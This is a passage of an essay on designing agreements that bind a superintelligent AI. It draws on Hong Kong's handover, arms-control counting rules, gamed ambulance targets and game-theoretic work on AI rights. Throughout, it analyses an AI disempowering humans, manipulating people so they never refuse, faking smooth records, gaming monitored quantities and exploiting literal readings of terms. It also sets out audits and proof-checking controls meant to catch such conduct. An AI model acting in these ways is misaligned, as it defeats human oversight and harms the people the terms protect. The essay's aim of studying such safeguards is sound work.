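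| Promise | Type | Situation after 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong stays a free port and pays no taxes to Beijing | Result | Kept |
| It keeps its own freely convertible currency | Result | Kept |
| People keep freedom of speech and of the press | Result, but hard to measure | The newspaper *Apple Daily* closed after police arrested its editors and officials froze its assets |
| Elections choose the legislature | Procedure | Elections continue, and a committee vets every candidate |
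| Local courts have the final say | Procedure | The courts continue, and the chief executive chooses which judges may hear national security cases |
| Changes to the legislature's election rules need two-thirds of its members (Basic Law) | Procedure | Beijing changed the rules without that vote |

In June 2020, after a year of mass protests, Beijing imposed a national security law that Hong Kong's legislature never voted on. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. In March 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules. The legislature grew from 70 seats to 90, but the number of seats directly elected by ordinary voters fell from 35 to 20. At the next election turnout was about 30%, compared with 58% in 2016, and almost every winner supported the government.

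The British government declared in March 2021 that China was in a state of "ongoing non-compliance" with the Joint Declaration. China says it has kept its promises and that the new rules improved Hong Kong's democracy. It also says the promises were statements of its own policy, which Britain has had no right to supervise since 1997. The two governments agree on how many seats there are and who fills them, but not on whether that counts as a breach, and the Joint Declaration names no court to decide.

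China had also kept a residual right. Under the Basic Law, a committee of its national legislature can give the final interpretation of the text. It first used this power in 1999, after Hong Kong's highest court ruled that many children born on the mainland could live in the city. If a superintelligence had the last word on what an agreement meant, it would also decide what the humans' veto and voting rights covered.

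China kept the economic promises partly because it benefits from having a financial centre, whereas free elections could have produced a government it didn't want. It might also have broken a promise of a particular result if that result had conflicted with its interests, so this case doesn't show that guaranteed results are safer than procedures.

One procedural right, the right to leave, did help people in Hong Kong. In 2021 Britain opened a new visa route to Hong Kong residents with British National (Overseas) status and their families, and more than 150,000 people had used it to move to Britain by 2025. They could use this right because another country was willing to take them, but people who wanted to leave a world run by one superintelligence would have nowhere to go.

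### Are guarantees just gifts?

A guarantee and a veto are both promises, so the commitment problem applies to both. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use simple games to study which promises to AIs self-interested humans would have reason to keep.

They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI means permanently disempowering people. Then Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans can now exploit an AI by making it work for them, and the AI can obey or attack. In each cell of the table, the first payoff is the humans' and the second is the AI's:

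| Humans | AI | No rights | Basic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (or exploit, under the protections) | Attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Attack (or exploit) | Ignores (or obeys) | 5,000 / 0 | 3,500 / 1,500 |
| Ignore | Attacks | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Ignore | Ignores (or obeys) | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

With no rights, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

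The protections move 1,500 from humans to an AI that doesn't fight back. The AI now prefers obeying, which gives it 1,500, to attacking, which gives it 1,000. Humans prefer exploiting it for 3,500 to leaving it alone for 3,000. The result is stable but odd, because humans are safe only while they exploit the AI, which would do best by attacking if they left it alone.

Salib and Goldstein think this peace is fragile for two reasons. First, it works only if humans give up more than 1,000 but less than 2,000. If they give up too little, the AI will attack, and if they have to give up too much, they will prefer to leave the AI alone. If attacking an unresisting opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer satisfies both conditions. Second, the protections may not be credible, because everything the AI gains from them comes out of the humans' share, so humans always have a reason to take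 it back. An AI that expects them to do that will attack first.

Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm let the two sides trade. Humans might sell an AI computing time in return for a vaccine, and each would get something it valued more than what it gave up. In the game, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than 5,000, so attacking is no longer the better choice. A court can enforce a contract for computing time, but it can't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim wouldn't be left to sue.

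The arithmetic depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight people give to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But discounted gains add up to a limited sum, however many trades there are. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, all of them together are worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. The AI would therefore have to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's or more if it traded once a day, and at more than 99.94% if it traded once a year.

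Both sides may also attack even when they could trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. To avoid this, each side has to believe that the other will choose trade, and Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by signalling this.

### Turning the table round

Guarantees from a superintelligence to humans have the same defect. If the players are swapped, the AI's payoff for exploiting people is 3,500, while people get 1,500 for obeying. A promised population or band of sunlight is a transfer that the AI could take back at any time.

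As in Mohseni's model, the defect gets worse as the AI gets stronger and humans lose their leverage. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of roughly human-level power, with a wide margin on either side. They write of systems strong enough to ignore any harm humans could do to them: "We are dead either way." When Filan pressed the point in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed that an AI with nothing to fear from humans isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

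Instead of guaranteed results, humans could ask the AI for property and contract rights, so that it gained from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could work even if the AI were better than people at every task, depending on what the AI is short of. Suppose a repair takes a human 30 kilowatt-hours of food and heating, and takes the AI one kilowatt-hour and one hour of chip time. The AI may hire the human if it is short of chips, but if it is short of energy, it will do the repair itself and also want the human's 30 kilowatt-hours.

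A guarantee might also benefit a superintelligence that worries about rivals, by giving people something to lose. Salib and Goldstein point out that threats of punishment can't deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down. Similarly, people who expect to lose everything have no reason to refrain from building a rival AI.

An AI's promise to respect a human veto is probably less credible than its promise to guarantee a result, at least if the AI is selfish. The AI can estimate what it would give up to keep the human population at eight billion or more. Under a veto, it loses nothing if humans approve everything and an enormous amount if they refuse the project that matters most to it, and the agreement doesn't limit that loss. Even an AI that always kept its word might refuse to sign such an agreement.

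Salib and Goldstein doubt that AIs need political rights. In an earlier summary, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), they called such rights "likely superfluous" for reducing the risk, and in the longer article they make no strong prediction. They note that votes could protect AIs' property against ruinous taxes. But they add that foreign companies and immigrants mostly keep their property without voting, because governments gain from their business. By that reasoning, humans without a vote would be safe as long as the AI profited from them.

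The games also leave out an AI that keeps its agreements without caring about people. Such an AI would honour both a guarantee and a veto, even when doing so was against its interests.

### What regulators do

Regulators face a milder version of this choice when they deal with companies that know more than they do. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out three options in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a filter on every chimney. It can set a performance standard, such as a limit on what leaves the chimney. Or it can require companies to plan, such as by having a food factory list the points where contamination could occur and monitor each one.

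Coglianese and Lazer recommend performance standards where the regulator can measure the result, and technology standards where firms are so alike that one solution suits them all. They recommend planning requirements for the remaining cases, but warn that firms may make only a token effort. Planning requirements work only if inspectors can tell a serious plan from paperwork.

Their rule supports outcome terms for things humans can measure, such as deaths and daylight. But their advice for unmeasurable things doesn't carry over to a superintelligence, because humans couldn't judge its plans. A right that humans exercise themselves, such as a veto, avoids this problem. To check that the AI obeyed a veto, people only need to know what they refused and what it then did, not how it reached its decision.

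### What happens after people say no

People can therefore test a procedural right by counting refusals and checking whether the AI honoured them. If a council refused a reactor, for example, anyone can visit the site and see whether one was built.

Humans can learn more from a good record if it includes more refusals. If the AI has honoured all of 30 similar refusals, humans could be 95% confident that it would ignore fewer than about one in ten. After 300, the figure falls to about one in a hundred. If humans have never refused anything, the record gives no evidence of whether the AI would honour a refusal.

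The Soviet constitution gave each republic the right to leave the union from 1924. No republic tried to use it until Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Moscow responded with an economic blockade, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius. Because no republic had tested the right in its first 66 years, nobody could have shown during that time that Moscow would not respect it.

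A record of honoured refusals can mislead too. Hong Kong's government shelved a national security bill in 2003 after a huge march. In 2015 the legislature voted down an election plan that Beijing supported, and the old rules stayed. In 2019 the government withdrew an extradition bill after months of protest. All three refusals held, but Beijing then imposed its own security law in 2020 and its own election rules in 2021. Hong Kong's economy had meanwhile fallen from about 18% of the size of mainland China's in 1997 to under 3%, so it had less economic leverage to back its refusals.

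Inspectors would also have to decide what honouring a refusal means. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and accepted it in 2009, after their government had won assurances on tax, neutrality and other matters. The second vote might have been a fair response to a new offer, or a failure to respect the first vote. A superintelligence could rename a project and ask again every week, so the count would have to include repeated requests, and the agreement could bar them for, say, ten years. The count should also give more weight to refusals of projects the AI wanted more, because otherwise an AI could score well by accepting refusals of a hundred footbridges and still build a reactor that people had refused.

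The test fails completely if people never refuse. The AI could bring this about by being very persuasive or by making refusal unbearable, as it would be for the town below the dam. The record would then contain no breach, just as it would if people had liked every proposal.

Humans could make sure some refusals continue by refusing proposals at random, say one in twenty, and keeping the reason secret. The AI would then have to keep stopping, including on projects it badly wanted. People would lose some good projects, and they would learn only whether the AI obeys, not whether they could still make up their own minds.

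To check for manipulation, people could ask a randomly chosen panel with no contact with the AI to judge the same proposals. If the panel refused 30% of them and the public refused 2%, the gap would need explaining. But it wouldn't prove manipulation, because the public would have heard the AI's reasons, and some of them might be good.

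## Can terms be written so that they are hard to game?

Refusing proposals at random works because the AI can't prepare for it, and negotiators can use similar methods when they specify the promised results. Treaty negotiators and health officials have already tried several of these on human opponents, but the methods would probably work less well against a superintelligence.

### Counting the worst case

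SALT I left warheads out because nobody could count them from a satellite. Later negotiators agreed on what to assume instead. SALT II, signed in 1979, set a separate limit on launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines these as all launchers of any type that a side had developed and tested for such missiles. Testing one launcher therefore put every silo of that type under the limit, whatever it held.

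START I, signed in 1991, gave each type of missile an agreed number of warheads and limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Under the State Department's *START Treaty* text, even an empty launcher counts as containing a missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says each side could keep 154 heavy missiles with ten warheads each, and neither side could test a missile with more warheads than the agreed number.

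Counting rules can resolve ambiguity against the side that could clear it up. An agreement with an AI could count as dead anyone whom human inspectors can't find and meet, and assume that a sealed AI building uses all the power its cooling system can handle. The AI would then gain by letting humans look. SALT II's rule on bombers created a similar incentive. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text* counts every bomber of a listed type as a heavy bomber unless visible features show that it can't do a heavy bomber's job.

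The missile rules relied on generals' reluctance to trust an untested missile, and on tests being easy to see. A superintelligence might trust its simulations and test nothing. It could also build something that fits no listed type, so the agreement would have to put every unrecognised object in the worst category, and the AI might refuse to sign on those terms.

Negotiators can also agree to a counting rule that gives too low a number. New START (2010) counts the actual warheads on missiles but counts each bomber as one warhead (Article III, printed in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 of them would count as 50 warheads but could carry 1,000. A critic in New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* cited this rule to argue that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at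 all.

### The eight-minute spike

From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The government then began publishing ratings that depended heavily on this target, and managers of failing services risked losing their jobs. By the end of the first year even the worst service was reaching nearly 70%. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that the other UK countries, which had the same target but no such ratings, missed it by wide margins.

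Some of the improvement was false. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of the ambulance services. The number of arrivals should decline gradually with each minute, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. The share of calls that a service classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so the services were not all measuring the same thing.

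Hospitals gamed their targets too. Officially, 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had. Some hospitals left people in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 people lost their sight over two years.

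Bevan and Hood suggest that officials publish the rules but make the checks unpredictable. Drivers, for example, may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. They also want independent auditors to check the data and inspectors to visit in person, partly because staff often tell inspectors about gaming. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not to end it.

Humans could publish a list of 10,000 quantities that the AI must maintain, and roll dice at the end of each year to choose 100 to check. If the AI had failed to maintain 5% of them, inspectors would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one failure. If it had failed on only ten, the chance would be about 10%. Inspectors should therefore check the most important quantities every year and choose the others at random. They couldn't rely on a spike in the records to reveal cheating, because a superintelligence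 that faked its records would make them look smooth.

Negotiators could also write a second list on paper, seal copies in several vaults and ask the AI to promise to preserve everything on it. An AI that kept its word but hadn't seen the list would have to preserve anything people might plausibly have written down. However, a superintelligence that knew the drafters well could guess most of the list. It might also refuse to make a promise if it couldn't estimate how hard the promise would be to keep.

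### Bundles and ties

The simplest way to protect more goods is to list more of them in the terms. In England, less urgent ambulance patients had no target of their own, and some waited several hours, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Reformers later introduced a new set of targets and measured the response to the most urgent calls by when the right vehicle arrived.

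Even if the AI supplies every item on a list, the items may be useless together. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes contracts that a computer program enforces on AI agents. It gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Similarly, an AI that had promised a home for every family and a school for every child could build the schools a thousand kilometres from the homes. The term should describe how the items fit together, such as "a school within half an hour of every home".

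A tied term links what humans get to what the AI takes for itself or gives to others. The 1% energy share is one example. Another model is the most-favoured-nation clause in trade treaties, under which a country must offer its partner any tariff cut it gives to a third country. Humans could ask for treatment at least as good as the AI gives any other AI, and would then benefit from any bargaining power those AIs had.

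States have found ways around clauses that require equal treatment. In a 1904 treaty with Switzerland, Germany cut its duty on dappled or brown cattle that had been raised at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. Any country could qualify for the lower rate, but few outside the Alps had such cattle. A superintelligence could similarly offer humans and AIs equal access to a resource that only machines can use.

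### Terms that need other things

A more promising approach is to list a good that people can't have without other goods. Suppose the AI promises that people in every district will build, repair and run the instruments that monitor the agreement. To do this, they would need teachers, workshops and spare parts, which the term doesn't mention.

Natural dependence of this kind can disappear, as dependence on pollinating insects does once a machine replaces them. But if the term requires people to build the instruments, a machine that builds better ones doesn't satisfy it. To game the term, the AI would have to exploit the definition of building, for example by having people snap together kits it had designed. The term should therefore require the builders to understand what they build, and outside examiners could test that by breaking an instrument and watching whether the local technicians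 can repair it.

An even broader term would promise that most people who are free to leave the AI's sphere choose to stay. People leave places for many reasons, including boredom, fear and having no say in their lives, so the AI would have to meet needs that nobody had listed. About three million people left East Germany from 1949 to 1961, and high production figures would not have offset their departure under such a term. In August 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving.

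The term about leaving therefore has to guarantee that people are free to leave, as well as that few do. It also has to guarantee a decent alternative that the AI doesn't control, because otherwise the AI could keep people by ruining the alternative or persuading them it was worse. Inspectors could offer a random sample of people free transport and a house elsewhere, to check whether people were staying only because they couldn't afford to move.

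### Five goods, four agreements

The least-cost model can show the difference between these approaches. As before, an unlisted good survives only if it saves the AI more than $u - r$, the net gain from removing it. With invented yearly figures:

| Good | What the AI gains by removing it ($u-r$) |
|---|---|
| Eight billion living people | 10 |
| Schools | 3 |
| Workshops that people run | 4 |
| Instruments that people build and run | 1 |
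| Forests | 5 |

Assume that people can't build the instruments without schools and workshops, and that no other good depends on another, except that every human activity needs some people. Four agreements would then give these results:

| What the agreement lists | What survives | What the AI gives up each year |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 10 |
| People, schools and forests | All three | 18 |
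| Instruments | Instruments, schools, workshops and a few million people | About 8 |
| People and instruments | People, instruments, schools and workshops | 18 |

The second and fourth agreements demand the same amount from the AI, but the fourth protects four goods with two terms. In the third, one term protects three goods, but nearly all of humanity is lost because the work needs only a few million people. A good that is protected only because a listed good requires it survives only in the amount required, so the schools in the fourth agreement might teach nothing except instrument repair.

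The fourth agreement also loses the forests, because nothing on its list depends on them. Someone who cared more about forests than workshops might prefer the second agreement. Drafters would need to know in advance which terms depend on many of the things people value, and choose those.

### Changing the terms later

A list of outcomes chosen today will not suit the world in fifty years, so negotiators might set dates for revising it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is an example. Governments first agreed to halve their use of certain chemicals and to have experts review the evidence at least every four years. In 1990 they agreed to stop using the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

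The protocol worked partly because no side expected to be helpless at the next meeting. In an agreement with an AI that keeps getting stronger, humans would go into each renegotiation with less bargaining power than before. The existing terms should therefore stay in force unless humans accept new ones. Letting only humans reopen the terms is also safer than letting both sides do so.

Negotiators can also set a trigger above the floor. If the floor is eight billion people and the trigger is 8.4 billion, a population falling by 2% a year would take about two and a half years to get from the trigger to the floor. If it fell by 10% a year, humans would have less than six months.

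An AI that knows what triggers a term can stay just short of triggering it. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical test of deaths in each practice, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about the test, he would probably have kept his murders below the level that would trigger it.

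### Contracts that a program can check

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a way to prevent an AI agent from breaking a contract. The parties write the terms in a formal language, and the agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the terms. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so a simple program can control a much cleverer agent.

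If $D(s,s')$ means that an action could take the records from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $C$ is the set of terms, the agent must prove that

$$\text{for every } s',\quad D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')$$

In their example, a family hires a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros. If the agent has already committed 900, it can prove that a booking of up to 1,100 including fees stays within the budget. It can't prove this for a booking of 1,200, so the Airlock rejects the request whether or not the agent is malicious.

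The terms can be as complicated as the parties like, because the Airlock never has to work out for itself whether an action is allowed. Only a few parts, such as the test for whether the contract is still running and the triggers for automatic remedies, must be simple enough for a program to decide.

The proof covers only the records. To protect anything in the world, the contract needs two further assumptions. The first, fidelity, is that the records describe the world correctly. A proof that the records show eight billion people is useless if someone has altered the census. The second, adequacy, is that if the records comply with the contract, the people are actually safe. The mismatched flight and hotel violate adequacy.

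The agent also has to be isolated, with no way of affecting what the contract protects except through the Airlock. That might be true of an AI that books hotels or operates the gates of a single dam, but it could hardly be true of a superintelligence that ran most of the world's mines, factories and power stations. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics by computer but haven't yet evaluated the system in practical use.

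In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of a contract matters. Two copies of the same AI model had to cross a small board by giving up coloured chips for each square, and often needed each other's chips. On boards where neither could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract. This rose to 79% when they negotiated a contract that the game carried out as code, but fell to 46% when another AI had to interpret their conversation instead.

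Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough to finish. After informal agreements, players proposed fewer additional deals, apparently because they thought they already had what they needed. People who sign a reassuring but loosely worded treaty with an AI might make the same mistake.

On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player scored 68% more with a code contract than without one, and the stronger player did about as well either way. But the game enforced the contracts automatically, and humans would have no such enforcement with a superintelligence. Wyse and colleagues tested only six models on a tiny board, and they suspect that precise contracts may do worse where nobody can foresee every outcome.

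### Precise or vague?

A more capable party can find gaps that the drafters missed. Suppose a treaty has 20 gaps and the drafters have a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and the AI needs only one that they missed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI helpers to search for absurd results that a draft would permit. This would improve the odds, but the helpers would probably be weaker than the superintelligence.

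Adding precise terms can also narrow the protection. In 1972 the American brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands. It promised to pay the seller 50 cents for every barrel it sold and to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. A new owner later cut back advertising and distribution, and Ballantine's sales collapsed. Falstaff could keep the precise promise by paying 50 cents on each barrel it still sold, even as the seller's income disappeared. The courts held that it had broken the vaguer promise to use its best efforts.

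The vague promise helped because a judge decided what it meant. With a superintelligence, there may be no judge, and everything depends on how the AI reads the clause. Suppose, with invented values, that a precise list protects 60 units of what people care about and a clause such as "people will be able to live well" protects between 10 and 90:

| Agreement | AI reads it in good faith | AI reads it to the letter |
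|---|---|---|
| Precise list | 60 | 60 |
| Vague clause | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 70 | 60 |

Having both the list and the vague clause protects less than the vague clause alone if the AI reads in good faith, because the AI might reasonably infer that people didn't care much about what they left off the list. With these numbers, humans should choose the vague clause alone only if they are more than about 71% confident of the AI's good faith. If adding a sentence that says the list only gives examples raised the good-faith figure for having both from 70 to 90, having both would always be at least as good as having either alone.

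Precise terms are better for things that people can count, and for cases where rival governments must agree that the AI has broken the agreement. They are also safer when nobody knows how the AI interprets promises. Vague terms are better for inventions and dangers that nobody can foresee, provided that humans make the final decision about what the terms mean or the AI interprets them as the people who signed would have.

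Before signing, humans could ask the AI how it would apply a vague clause to a thousand unusual cases, such as sedated people, frozen people or a town with food but no daylight. They could change the clause if they disliked an answer, and write the answers they accepted into the agreement. Those answers would then bind the AI even if it later preferred a narrower reading, but only in cases that somebody had thought to ask about.
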